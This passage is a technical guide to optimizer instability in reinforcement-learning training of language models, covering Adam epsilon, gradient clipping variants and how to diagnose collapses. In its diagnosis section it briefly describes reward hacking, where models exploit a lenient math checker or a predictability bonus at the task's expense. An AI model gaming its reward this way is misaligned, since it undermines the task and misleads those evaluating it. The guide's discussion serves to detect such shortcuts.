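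Suppose a layer's typical $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is $3\times10^{-9}$. The default epsilon cuts the layer's steps to 23% of the size they would have with an epsilon of zero. Lowering epsilon to $3\times10^{-10}$ raises that to 91%, which is equivalent to raising the layer's learning rate about fourfold. The earlier learning-rate sweep is then no longer evidence that the run is safe.

Computer arithmetic limits how small epsilon can be. A gradient of $10^{-18}$ adds only $10^{-39}$ to the second moment at $\beta_2=0.999$, and some code rounds 32-bit numbers that small to zero. The second moment would then stay at zero while the first moment did not, leaving epsilon as the whole denominator. The weight would move by 100 times the learning rate per step with an epsilon of $10^{-20}$, but by only 0.001 times the learning rate with an epsilon of $10^{-15}$.

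Changing epsilon is safer at the start of a run than in the middle. Lowering it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ immediately makes the steps of a weight with gradients of $10^{-14}$ almost a million times larger, and there may be billions of such weights. In a run already under way, restarting from a full checkpoint with a new warmup lets those weights start moving gradually.

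## Clipping, skipping or discarding large gradients

Adam's settings limit how far a large gradient can move each weight. An engineer can also shrink or discard the gradient before Adam uses it. The usual method is gradient clipping, whose effect depends on how the threshold compares with the run's typical gradient norm.

### One spike, four thresholds

Suppose the norm is usually 0.2, and then one batch produces a norm of 20, with every weight's gradient 100 times its usual size. The last two columns compare Adam's step on that batch with an ordinary step, for $\beta_1=0.9$:

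| Threshold | Ordinary norm after clipping | Spike after clipping | Step at beta2 0.999 | Step at beta2 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Clipping gradients at a threshold of 10 halves the spike but hardly changes the step, because Adam already limits steps this large. A threshold of 1, a common choice in pretraining, reduces the spike to five times the usual gradient size.

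A threshold of 0.1 is below even the ordinary gradient norm, so clipping normalises every gradient to the same length. This halves the ordinary gradients, but Adam cancels a constant factor, so ordinary steps stay the same size as long as epsilon is negligible. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would have no further effect for the same reason, so smaller steps require a lower learning rate.

Normalising makes the average gradient slightly less precise, because a batch with two groups of mixed results then has as much influence as a batch with 18, although it contains far less information. If noise dominates the gradients, normalising these two batches before averaging them reduces precision as much as leaving them unclipped and using 20% less data.

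Tight clipping also keeps Adam's steps from growing when the gradient norm rises slowly. If the norm doubles over 100 steps after a long steady period, the steps become 1.9 times larger at $\beta_2=0.999$, because the second-moment estimate lags behind, but only 1.1 times larger at $\beta_2=0.95$. With a clipping threshold below the starting norm, they don't grow.

### How one spike can stall a run

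An unclipped spike also makes Adam's later steps smaller, which can slow recovery from a collapse. If a weight's squared gradient is usually 1, a spike 100 times the usual size adds $(1-\beta_2)\times10{,}000$ to the second moment. At $\beta_2=0.999$, the second moment rises from 1 to 11, and each later gradient has $\sqrt{11}\approx3.3$ times less effect. At $\beta_2=0.95$, it rises to 501, and later gradients at first have 22 times less effect. For about 36 steps, this reduction can be hard to see because what remains of the spike in the first moment keeps moving the weight in the spike's direction.

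The excess in the second moment shrinks by a factor of $\beta_2$ per step. It takes about 2,300 steps to fall to the usual level at $\beta_2=0.999$, and about 120 at $\beta_2=0.95$. Even then, the steps are only 71% of their usual size. If the initial excess is $E$ times the usual second moment, the total shortfall, in ordinary steps, is about

$$\frac{2}{\ln(1/\beta_2)}\,\ln\frac{1+\sqrt{1+E}}{2}$$

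| Spike that reaches Adam | Beta2 | Initial shrinkage of later steps | Ordinary steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the usual size | 0.999 | 3.3-fold | 1,540 |
| 100 times the usual size | 0.95 | 22-fold | 96 |
| 5 times the usual size | 0.999 | 1.01-fold | 12 |
| 5 times the usual size | 0.95 | 1.5-fold | 8 |

At $\beta_2=0.999$, one unclipped spike shrinks the updates for more steps than many reinforcement learning runs last. A spike can therefore stall a run as well as lower its reward. After such a spike, the gradient norm may look normal while the weights barely move and the reward flattens. When a run stalls because all the advantages are zero, the norm falls towards zero instead.

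*SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this after-effect with random gradients and a spike about 30 times the typical size. The first moment recovered after roughly 50 steps, but the second moment had not recovered when the simulation ended at 200 steps.

### Tight clipping in INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* provides the main evidence on tight gradient clipping in reinforcement learning. The gradient norm kept rising in its larger models. Clipping thresholds of 0.05 to 0.1 substantially delayed this rise and the collapses that followed, but didn't eliminate them. The team saw no significant slowdown in learning from this clipping. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the reference model also delayed collapse, but slowed learning.

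Model size affects the gradient norm even when training is healthy. If each weight has a gradient of the same typical size, the norm grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a 32-billion-parameter model has a norm 4.6 times that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A clipping threshold of 0.1 is then much tighter for the larger model. However, model size can't explain why the norm kept rising during training.

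Clipping probably delayed the collapses because it stopped the rising gradient norm from enlarging Adam's steps. It couldn't prevent them if the gradients pointed in a harmful direction, since clipping doesn't change their direction.

The team built its final model on QwQ-32B, the less stable of the two 32-billion-parameter models it compared. With a threshold of 0.1, the task reward rose significantly during the run. Delaying collapse can be enough if training ends before it happens. But the report doesn't give separate results for each threshold, so it's unclear whether 0.05 works better than 0.1, or how much either delayed collapse compared with a threshold of 1.

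#### Choosing a threshold

A reasonable starting threshold is two to three times the median gradient norm after warmup, or about 0.5 in the example above. Clipping then leaves ordinary gradients unchanged, and the spike of 20 causes a step about 2.5 times the ordinary size at $\beta_2=0.999$. If a large model still becomes unstable, a threshold at or below its usual gradient norm is worth trying, as in *INTELLECT-2*.

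Logging the share of steps on which gradients are clipped helps show when gradient norms are growing. If the share rises from a few percent to nearly all steps, the norm has grown and clipping has become normalisation, rescaling almost every gradient to the same norm. Raising the threshold at that point would allow larger steps when the run may be unstable. A threshold copied from another project may be far too loose or too tight if the model size or the scale of the loss differs.

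### Thresholds that adapt to recent gradients

Adaptive methods calculate the clipping threshold from data gathered during the run. *CAST* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these methods in pretraining. ZClip detects spikes using running statistics of the whole model's gradient norm. AdaGC gives each tensor (an array of weights, such as one layer's matrix) its own threshold, based on that tensor's earlier gradient norms, measured after clipping.

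Computing the running average from clipped norms keeps one spike from raising the threshold much. Suppose the threshold is 1.3 times the average, and the average moves 5% of the way towards each new norm (the constants used in CAST). If the average is 1 and a spike with norm 100 enters it unclipped, the average rises to 5.95, and the next gradient could be 7.7 times the usual size without being clipped. If the spike is clipped first, it enters the average as 1.3, and the average rises only to 1.015.

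But an adaptive threshold also rises when the gradient norm grows slowly. In this example, the threshold can grow by up to 1.5% per step. A norm that doubles over 100 steps grows by only 0.7% per step, so the rule would never clip it. This is a serious weakness if the gradual climb in *INTELLECT-2* is typical of large reinforcement learning runs. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would be a simple fix.

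#### Clipping some directions more than others

CAST also changes what clipping does to a matrix. A gradient matrix can be large along a few directions and ordinary along the rest, and its singular values measure its size along each direction. Global clipping scales them all by the same factor. CAST instead applies

$$\phi_\tau(\sigma)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma/\tau)^2}}$$

to each singular value $\sigma$, with threshold $\tau$. Suppose that a matrix has singular values of 20 and 0.2. Global clipping to a norm of 1 reduces them to 1 and 0.01, so the ordinary direction almost disappears. With $\tau=1$, the formula gives 0.999 and 0.196. CAST first rescales rows and columns by their usual gradient sizes, so that it doesn't mistake a row with routinely large gradients for a spike.

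Li, Tan and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 19 billion parameters for 5,000 steps with each method. They measured the gradient norms before clipping and counted a spike whenever the norm exceeded twice the median of the previous 100 steps:

| Method | Validation loss | Spikes | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global clipping | 1.896 | 38 | 15.2 |
| ZClip | 1.894 | 75 | 918.8 |
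| AdaGC | 1.887 | 6 | 1.1 |
| CAST | 1.874 | 1 | 0.5 |

ZClip had twice as many gradient spikes as global clipping and a far larger maximum, but its final loss was no worse. The number of spikes before clipping is evidently a poor measure of how much damage they do once clipped. Each method had only one run, so the smallest differences in loss could be due to chance.

### SPAM

Huang and colleagues propose SPAM, an optimizer that clips the gradients of individual weights. They tracked gradients in language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and found many that were more than 50 times the average for the same weight, and some that were up to 1,000 times the average. These spikes coincided with small bumps in the loss. A few weights can spike without much effect on the gradient norm of the whole model.

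SPAM compares each squared gradient with Adam's second moment for that weight. If the ratio exceeds a limit $\theta$, it replaces the gradient with

$$\text{sign}(g)\,\sqrt{\theta v}$$

With their setting of $\theta=5{,}000$, a gradient may reach 71 times its usual size. This limit is loose because, at the default betas, a gradient of that size still moves the weight by 2.9 learning rates, close to the maximum of 3.2 for a single spike.

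SPAM also resets both of Adam's moments to zero every 500 steps, which removes the after-effect of any spike that gets through. A 150-step warmup after each reset limits the oversized first updates. In tests of SPAM, leaving out the warmup clearly worsened the results. Training loses the equivalent of about 75 full-size steps in every 500 to the warmup, far fewer than the 1,540 that can be lost to one large unclipped spike.

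The results below are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Model size | Adam | Adam with norm clipping | SPAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.09 | 33.33 | 30.46 |
| 350 million | 18.77 | 18.51 | 17.42 |
| 1 billion | 16.13 | 15.22 | 14.66 |

In supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, SPAM also averaged 66.7 on eight tasks, against 63.4 for Adam. Its fixed reset interval could be too long for reinforcement learning. If a spike occurred at step 50, the first reset would not come until step 500, and several of the runs that collapsed had failed by step 300. Resetting soon after a detected spike, with a new warmup, would suit such runs better.

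### Skipping a step

An engineer can also skip the update altogether. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a technical report on a medical language model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a rule for the early part of pretraining. The software skips a step if its gradient norm exceeds

$$1.2\times(\text{average of the last 100 stored norms})+0.1$$

but it never skips two steps in a row. With a usual norm of 0.2, the limit is 0.34, so the rule skips a norm of 20. If the next batch also produces a large norm, the update goes ahead, subject to ordinary clipping at a norm of 1.

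The team reasons that a large gradient can come either from unusual data or from a steep region of the loss around the current weights. Skipping the update helps with unusual data, because the next batch will probably be normal, but not with a steep region, which the model can leave only by updating. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the loss was more stable early in training.

Skipping batches with large gradients offers little protection in reinforcement learning once the model has begun to degenerate, because the model writes its own data. If it has started producing repetitive loops, skipping a batch leaves the model unchanged, and it will probably produce more loops in the next batch, which the rule then trains on. Skipping is better suited to an isolated bad token or a faulty reward.

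Code that skips a large gradient also has to skip Adam's step. If it sets the gradient to zero but still runs the optimizer, the first moment moves the weights by about 90% as much as in the previous step. The code has to skip any gradient that contains an infinite or undefined value, because scaling can't repair it.

### Dynamic Gradient Gating

*When to Stop Reusing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method designed specifically for reinforcement learning. Sampling often takes more than 80% of the computing time, so the method is meant to reduce it by reusing each batch, while avoiding the collapses that large importance ratios can cause.

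The experiments compared GRPO with and without reuse in six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were mathematics, online shopping, a text-based household game and answering questions with a search tool. With a fixed number of repeated updates, performance improved faster at first and then fell sharply. At the same time, the weights of the output layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible token, began to change much faster, while the attention and feed-forward layers remained stable. Without reuse, the output layer had no such surge, even over a full run.

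#### Why the output layer reacts

For a sampled token with importance ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, the gradient of the output layer's weights is

$$G=r\,A\,(e-\pi)\,h^\top$$

Here $h$ is the internal state entering the layer, $\pi$ is the vector of token probabilities, and $e$ is a vector with 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere. An inflated ratio therefore multiplies this gradient directly. The error reaches earlier layers by passing back through the layers in between, which usually weaken it. Miao and colleagues prove that an earlier layer's squared gradient is at most $C/(1-p)^2$ times the output layer's, where $p$ is the token's current probability. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they measured a median $C$ of about 0.005.

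For a token with a probability of 0.01, each earlier weight matrix then has at most about 0.5% of the output layer's squared gradient. But 250 such matrices together could still have as much squared gradient as the output layer. The bound is also useless for very likely tokens, because at $p=0.99$ it allows an earlier matrix to have 50 times the output layer's squared gradient.

A second theorem connects the output layer's gradient to how far the policy has moved since sampling. For a batch of $T$ tokens,

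$$\lVert G_{\text{batch}}\rVert^2\le c_{\max}(1+\hat\chi^2),\qquad \hat\chi^2=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}(r_i^2-1)$$

The divergence $\hat\chi^2$ is zero when every ratio is 1. The constant $c_{\max}$ is the largest squared gradient norm that any one token would have at a ratio of 1. If the squared gradient norm reaches $10\,c_{\max}$, the divergence must be at least 9.

In practice, the norm is rarely large enough for the theorem to give a useful bound. Suppose 10,000 tokens have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions. Averaging shrinks the squared norm to $c_{\max}/10{,}000$. If one token's ratio then rises to 100, the true divergence rises to 1 and the squared norm doubles, but the theorem guarantees only that the divergence is above −0.9998, which is already known because a divergence is never negative. The better reason to monitor this layer is that surges in its gradient norm coincided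 with falling performance in every setting the team examined.

#### A surge that the overall norm can hide

Miao and colleagues also plotted several possible warning signs for one collapsing run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The output layer's gradient norm jumped when performance began to fall, but the whole model's gradient norm, the share of clipped tokens and the divergence from the old policy showed no clear jump.

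The overall gradient norm includes the output layer's gradient, so either that layer's share must have been fairly small or the overall norm must have been very noisy. For example, if the overall norm is 0.2 and the output layer's part rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the overall norm rises only to 0.206. Global clipping would then barely reduce the output layer's fivefold increase. This also weakens the claim that the harmful gradient is concentrated in the output layer, because most of the total gradient was apparently elsewhere.

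#### The rule and its results

Dynamic Gradient Gating tracks the squared gradient norm of the output layer. At each update, it compares the latest change in this number with the previous 20 changes:

$$z=\frac{\text{latest change}-\text{mean of earlier changes}}{\text{standard deviation of earlier changes}}$$

If $z$ exceeds a threshold of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, the software discards the gradient before it reaches Adam, stops using the batch and samples a new one. It never discards the first update on a batch, and it makes at most four updates per batch.

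These thresholds are very low for detecting rare events. If the changes were normally distributed, 31% of them would exceed a threshold of 0.5, and a batch would receive about 2.5 updates on average. The method therefore works more like a variable limit on how many times each batch is reused than a way to detect exceptional spikes.

The team tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The table shows how much less sampling and time the method needed to match the final performance of GRPO with one update per batch:

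| Task | Reduction in sampling | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.6- to 2.9-fold | 1.4- to 1.5-fold |
| Household game | 2.2- to 2.5-fold | 1.9- to 2.1-fold |
| Online shopping | 2.0- to 2.9-fold | 1.3- to 1.8-fold |
| Questions with search | 2.2-fold | 1.6- to 1.8-fold |

It avoided the collapses seen with fixed reuse in all of these settings, including with three random seeds per model on one mathematics benchmark. It also beat fixed limits of one, two, three and four updates per batch, so its benefit doesn't come only from reusing batches less on average.

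These results are much better controlled than those for tight clipping in *INTELLECT-2*. But the method discards the gradient and ends the reuse at the same time, and the experiments don't separate their effects. A useful test would end the reuse but still apply the last gradient. The method also can't help a run that makes only one update per batch, such as the collapsing run in *Beyond Precision*, because it never acts on the first update.

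### Symptoms and useful signals

Clipping may limit large gradients without fixing what causes the collapse. It couldn't have prevented the first decline in the Qwen3-1.7B run, which came before the large spike, and it only delayed the collapses in *INTELLECT-2*.

Yet large gradients can do harm of their own. Huang and colleagues set spiked gradients to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model, and its final perplexity improved. Since they removed only the spikes, this is direct evidence of damage, though in pretraining. Most of the evidence for the alternatives to ordinary clipping comes from that stage too:

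| Method | Training stage | Extent of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tight norm clipping | Reinforcement learning | Models up to 32 billion parameters, no results by threshold |
| ZClip, AdaGC and CAST | Pretraining | One run each with a 19-billion-parameter model |
| SPAM | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Models up to 7 billion parameters |
| Skipping a step | Pretraining | A 3-billion-parameter model |
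| Dynamic Gradient Gating | Reinforcement learning | Two models on four kinds of task |

Another objection is that a rare, large gradient may contain something the model needs to learn. Both pretraining papers found that too much clipping harms the model. Lowering SPAM's limit to a $\theta$ of about 1,000, or 32 times a gradient's usual size, improved the model, but much lower limits made it worse. When Li, Tan and colleagues replaced CAST's adaptive threshold with a fixed one that clipped every eligible matrix, the validation loss rose from 1.874 to 1.922, higher than with any of the nine competing methods.

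Dynamic Gradient Gating matched or slightly exceeded the final performance of ordinary GRPO, so discarding some gradients doesn't necessarily hurt reinforcement learning. However, it discards a gradient only after the batch has contributed at least one update, so skipping whole batches could lose much more training signal.

The risk is greatest when correct responses are rare. In the earlier example with a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of the batches contain nothing to learn from, so their gradient is zero if there is no penalty for drift. If the gradients of the other batches have a norm of 0.2, each looks like a spike compared with the recent average. Baichuan's rule would then skip about 70% of these useful batches, while a fixed clipping threshold of 0.5 would leave all their gradients unchanged. Filling each batch with groups that have mixed results, as *INTELLECT-2* does, removes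 the zero gradients that make the useful batches look abnormal.

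## Finding out whether the optimizer caused a collapse

When a reward curve suddenly falls or jumps, the engineer should first stop the run and save three things: a full checkpoint from before the event, the responses sampled around it with their scores, and the unsmoothed logs. Different causes can produce very similar curves, so the diagnosis usually needs a test as well as a look at the logs:

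| Possible cause | First signs | Deciding test | Support for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too high | Gradient norm and entropy rise over many steps, then the reward falls | Rerun at a third of the rate, for long enough | Controlled reinforcement learning runs |
| One oversized gradient | The norm spikes on a batch with a normal reward, and later batches score worse | Replay that batch with the gradient clipped | Reasoned, not validated |
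| Out-of-date Adam averages | Wortsman and colleagues' RMS value is far above 1 in some layers | Clear the averages and warm up, against the same warmup alone | Reasoned, not validated |
| Large importance ratios | The largest ratios and the share of clipped tokens rise | Rerun with one update per batch | Controlled reinforcement learning runs |
| Training–inference mismatch | The two programs' probabilities move apart, sometimes without a spike | Rerun with a sampling program that matches the trainer | Controlled reinforcement learning runs |
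| Reward hacking | Training reward holds or rises while held-out accuracy falls | Score the responses independently, then correct the reward and rerun | Reasoned, not validated |
| Unstable step into a style that scores well | The reward jumps after a spike while accuracy falls | Four reruns, with and without clipping and a corrected reward | Reasoned, not validated |
| Scorer fault or length limit | Training reward falls while held-out accuracy holds | Rescore old responses, or allow longer ones | Reasoned, not validated |
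| Software fault | Any of the above | Rerun with the suspected feature switched off | One published pair of runs |

### Which curve moved first

The software samples and scores a batch before it computes the gradient. The reward logged at step 300 therefore describes the model as update 299 left it, and update 300 can affect the reward only from step 301. Two invented logs show why this matters:

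| Step | Run A, reward | Run A, gradient norm | Run B, reward | Run B, gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.61 | 6.0 | 0.38 | 6.0 |
| 301 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.4 |

In run A, a batch with a normal reward produced the spike and the reward fell afterwards, which fits a harmful update. In run B, the responses were already worse when the trainer computed the large gradient, so the spike can't have caused the first fall. The reward takes longer to fall after a harmful update if sampling runs behind training. *INTELLECT-2* used responses from weights two steps old, so damage from update 300 would first appear around step 303.

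Smoothing can reverse the order in which changes appear to happen. Ten steps after a sudden drop, an average over the last 20 steps shows only half of it. Held-out tests are often run too rarely to show the order, but the engineer can run them on any checkpoints saved between tests.

It also helps to choose a rule for when a curve has "moved" before looking at the logs, since almost any curve has a small bump that could fit a favored explanation. Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this for a series of GRPO experiments in *Two Clocks*. They counted a run as failed when its accuracy fell below half its best value so far. If that never happened, they looked for a gradient norm above four times its early median, followed by at least three of the next eight batches above the same limit. With an early median of 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and a single spike to 6 would not count.

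*INTELLECT-2* reports that entropy began to rise after about step 150 in every trial run, and a collapse followed. In the larger models, the gradient norm and the share of clipped tokens also climbed gradually. A slow build-up like this points more to accumulated change than to a single bad batch, so a rerun should start from a checkpoint saved before entropy began to rise. If entropy began to rise at step 150 and the reward fell at step 200, a checkpoint from step 190 may already contain most of the damage.

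All those runs collapsed, so we can't tell from them how often entropy rises harmlessly. A metric that changes before a collapse also isn't necessarily its cause. In *Beyond Precision*, response length surged about 200 steps before the collapse, but it also rises in healthy runs.

### Whether the model or only its score got worse

The next step is to compare responses to the same prompts from before and after the event, including the highest-scoring responses. In a plain collapse, the responses are visibly worse, and training reward and held-out accuracy both fall, whereas in reward hacking, training reward stays level or rises while accuracy falls.

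*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes collapses caused by the reward design. Agents trained with GRPO received an extra reward for accurate predictions, and they learned to make their situation predictable at the expense of the task. Validation performance reached zero by step 30 in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 65 in an 8-billion one and step 85 in a 4-billion one. The team had expected the largest model to last longest. They now explain the timing by how fast each model learned to be predictable compared with how fast it learned the task. Entropy also fell before these collapses, so falling entropy can't show whether the reward or the optimizer is at fault.

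*The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a guide to monitoring GRPO, recommends watching the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. A sudden drop often means that the model has found a shortcut, but the standard deviation also shrinks when the model learns to do the task properly or when its performance collapses. With a pass-or-fail reward, for example, it is 0.22 whether the model solves a prompt 95% of the time or 5% of the time. Telling these cases apart requires checking the average reward and reading the responses. If the reward adds up several parts, such as format and correctness, plotting each part separately can show which one the model is exploiting.

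When training reward falls but held-out accuracy stays the same, the length limit may be the cause. As von Csefalvay points out, a program cut off in the middle may not compile, so it scores zero even if the model's approach was sound. Suppose the model solves 60% of the problems when it finishes its response. If the share of unfinished responses rises from 5% to 40%, the average reward falls from 0.57 to 0.36 with no loss of ability. Sampling again with a longer limit would test this explanation. A broken scorer could also be the cause. Rescoring responses saved before the drop tests for this, because their scores should not change if the scorer still works.

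The held-out test has to be large enough to trust. Verma mentions an evaluation with 36 samples whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent samples and 2.2 with 500, so a ten-point drop on the smaller test could easily be chance.

#### An unstable step that raises the reward

The most confusing case combines an optimizer problem with a flaw in the reward. Suppose a math checker accepts any response containing the correct answer, and the model lists dozens of candidate answers in 0.1% of its responses. A batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each then has only about a 40% chance of containing such a list, so the model may train for a long time without learning to exploit the flaw.

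Suppose an oversized update then raises the share of lists to 10% by chance. The next batch contains about 51 lists, spread over roughly 36 of the 64 groups. The lists score above their group averages, so the policy gradient makes the style still more common. The training reward jumps, accuracy falls, and the run looks like ordinary reward hacking, although the oversized update made the style common before the flawed reward reinforced it.

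Four reruns from a checkpoint before the spike can separate the effect of the large update from that of the flawed reward. Two use the original reward and two use the corrected one, with and without gradient clipping in each case. If the lists spread even with clipping, the flawed reward was enough to cause them. If clipping stops them, the large update was the trigger, but the flaw remains and the model may still learn to exploit it later. If accuracy falls after the spike even with the corrected reward, the update itself did damage. This design is inferred from how GRPO works and has not been validated.

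### Software faults

The clearest published example of a software fault that looks like an optimizer problem is in *INTELLECT-2*, where torch.compile caused a collapse. The collapse came early in the run the team plotted but late in others, so its timing doesn't identify the cause.

One pair of runs could differ by chance, but that is unlikely when the same failure occurs at several model sizes. The team suspected a single faulty kernel, a small program that performs one operation on the GPU, but they switched the tool off everywhere without isolating the kernel. This slightly increased memory use.

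A shorter check uses one saved batch and one checkpoint. The engineer computes the gradient with the suspected feature on and then off, and compares the size and direction of the two gradients. Rounding causes small differences, but a large one suggests a fault. The batch should include the longest responses, because some faults may appear only at certain lengths. This check is based on reasoning and has not been validated, but it takes only minutes, so it makes sense to do it before any long rerun.

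Sampling can fail too. *INTELLECT-2* used volunteers' computers for sampling, and each one compared a checksum of its downloaded weights with the trainer's and discarded any copy that didn't match. The system also rejected rewards and advantages outside preset bounds. Some of these checks were meant to stop cheating, but they would also catch accidental errors. If the responses changed after someone made sampling faster, Verma first compares the new sampler's token probabilities with those of ordinary 16-bit sampling. In a mixture-of-experts model, he also checks whether tokens now go to different experts.

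### Reruns that change one thing

The first rerun should change nothing. GRPO samples new responses each time, so even an unchanged run takes a different course. Without this comparison, it's hard to tell whether a changed setting prevented the collapse or the run avoided it by chance.

Chance can strongly affect whether a run collapses. In *Two Clocks*, two runs with identical settings (batches of 512 responses and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$) ended with accuracies of 0.229 and 0.048, because the second failed late. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the two accuracies were 0.199 and 0.013. If runs collapse half the time without any change, a single run with a change that has no effect still has a 50% chance of surviving. The chance that every run survives falls to 12.5% with three runs and about 3% with five.

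Suppose three unchanged reruns all collapse and three changed ones all survive. If the change made no difference, the chance that all three collapses would fall among the unchanged runs would be 1 in 20. With two runs of each kind, the equivalent chance would be 1 in 6, so three seeds per setting are a sensible minimum.

#### A lower learning rate

If a run survives at a third of the learning rate, smaller updates are enough to prevent or delay the collapse, but this doesn't explain why the original updates did harm. In *Beyond Precision*, lowering the rate also kept the mismatch small, so the result is consistent with either an optimizer problem or a numerical one.

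The rerun also has to be long enough for a delayed collapse to appear. Say the original run collapsed at step 300 and the rerun starts from step 250 at a third of the learning rate. If the updates drift steadily in one direction, the rerun needs 150 steps to move the weights as far as the original run did in its last 50, so the collapse should come at step 400. If the weights wander at random, the distance they move grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the rerun needs 450 steps and the collapse should come at step 700. In either case, surviving until step 350 wouldn't show that the lower rate prevented the collapse.

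*Two Clocks* compares these two possibilities. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems and derived how many responses a run can use before it fails. With a learning rate $\eta$ and $b$ responses per update, the two predictions are

$$N_{\text{drift}}\propto\frac{\sqrt b}{\eta}\qquad\qquad N_{\text{noise}}\propto\frac{b}{\eta^2}$$

Without ratio clipping, runs with batches of 512 responses failed after 648 updates, and runs with batches of 4,096 failed after 56 to 80. The team split each batch into eight updates, so both sets of runs failed after very roughly 30,000 to 40,000 responses. This agreement doesn't show which formula is right, because the team raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and under that scaling both formulas predict the same number of responses at any batch size. However, the team's fits to the failure points favoured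 steady drift.

That counts against the idea that a model tolerates only a limited amount of random movement, an idea that fitted the schedules in *Beyond Precision*. However, *Two Clocks* used quite different settings, with gradient clipping switched off and mostly higher learning rates. Until someone tests both explanations in the same setting, the longer rerun is the safer choice.

#### Different batches

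Rerunning from the checkpoint with the prompts in a different order tests whether particular data caused the spike. If the spike occurs whenever certain prompts appear, those prompts or their scoring are worth checking. If it occurs near the same step with different prompts, the state of the model or the optimizer is more likely to be responsible. A spike may also require a combination of particular data and a particular state, as in PaLM's pretraining.

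In reinforcement learning, the data includes sampled responses as well as prompts, so the engineer should also replay the saved responses from the same checkpoint. If they reproduce the spike and newly sampled responses to the same prompts don't, particular responses triggered it, perhaps through a single token with a very large ratio.

#### Cleared averages and a clipped gradient

A rerun can test whether out-of-date Adam averages caused the collapse. It keeps the weights, clears the averages and the step count together, and warms up the learning rate. Because the warmup temporarily lowers the learning rate, it could prevent the collapse by itself, so a second rerun needs the same warmup with the original averages. The result points to the averages only if the first rerun does not collapse and the second does.

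Clipping gradients at two or three times their usual norm changes little except the spikes. If the run then does not collapse, the collapse required a large gradient, though something else may have made the gradient large. If the run still collapses at about the same point, gradients of ordinary size caused it. Clipping below the usual norm affects every step, which makes the result harder to interpret.

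Testing ratio clipping requires a separate rerun. In *Two Clocks*, restoring clipping delayed the collapse by a factor of about two with small batches and four with large ones. As with the learning rate, a rerun that ends soon after the point where the original run failed could make it seem that the change prevented the collapse when it only delayed it.

#### Precision and the sampling program

The best test for mismatch is to replace the sampling program with one that computes the same probabilities as the trainer, as VeXact does. If training collapses with the original program but not with the matching one, mismatch was necessary for the collapse. Changing the number format is a weaker test because it may leave much of the mismatch in place. The FP16 run in *Beyond Precision* also collapsed, but that didn't rule out mismatch.

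Before doing such a rerun, the engineer can log the difference between the two programs' probabilities for each token. The usual measure of distance from the old policy cannot replace this log. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, that measure rose clearly when the trainer used the sampling program's probabilities as the denominator of the ratio, but it did not reveal the first decline when the trainer recomputed them.

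### Disturbing a healthy run on purpose

Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing it in a rerun or by adding it to a healthy run. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, using sudden increases in the learning rate, noise added to the weights and reversed gradients.

In an experiment with a simulated two-legged robot learning to run, a brief spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3, stayed stable. All three had performed about equally well before the spike, so performance didn't predict which would stay stable. The experiment shows that one disturbance can destroy a PPO run, but not that collapses in ordinary training start this way. The network was also far smaller than a language model.

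The team also disturbed the training of language models, and gradients from different batches stopped agreeing in direction immediately after each disturbance. This signal may help to date an event, but it can't give warning because it appears after the damage. Zhang and colleagues also report that a combination of signals drifted before performance collapsed, but they found this by looking back from known collapses and don't claim that it predicts them.

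A similar test could help explain a language model's collapse. The engineer would start from a healthy checkpoint and apply the suspected update at one, two and five times its original size, continuing training after each. If the run recovers even from the largest update, the original was probably not enough to cause the collapse alone. The engineer would scale the update by multiplying the learning rate, because Adam partly cancels an increase in the gradient. This version of the test is based on reasoning and has not been validated.

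### How far to trust a warning sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested warning signals on 100 failed training runs and 200 matched healthy ones. The failures included reward collapses and other problems. At 2% of the planned run length before a failure, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one in 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10% before a failure, they did so in 61–67%.

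The team then ran the monitors at checkpoints during training and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general method, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curves, detected 41% of the failures. Language models that were also given each run's settings and code detected 36%. A limit on the distance from the reference model did better, but mainly because 38 of the failures were defined by that same measure.

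A monitor with these rates would be hard to use in practice. If 10 of 100 runs were going to fail, it would give about 4 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. An alarm would justify saving a checkpoint and running a held-out test, but not abandoning the run.

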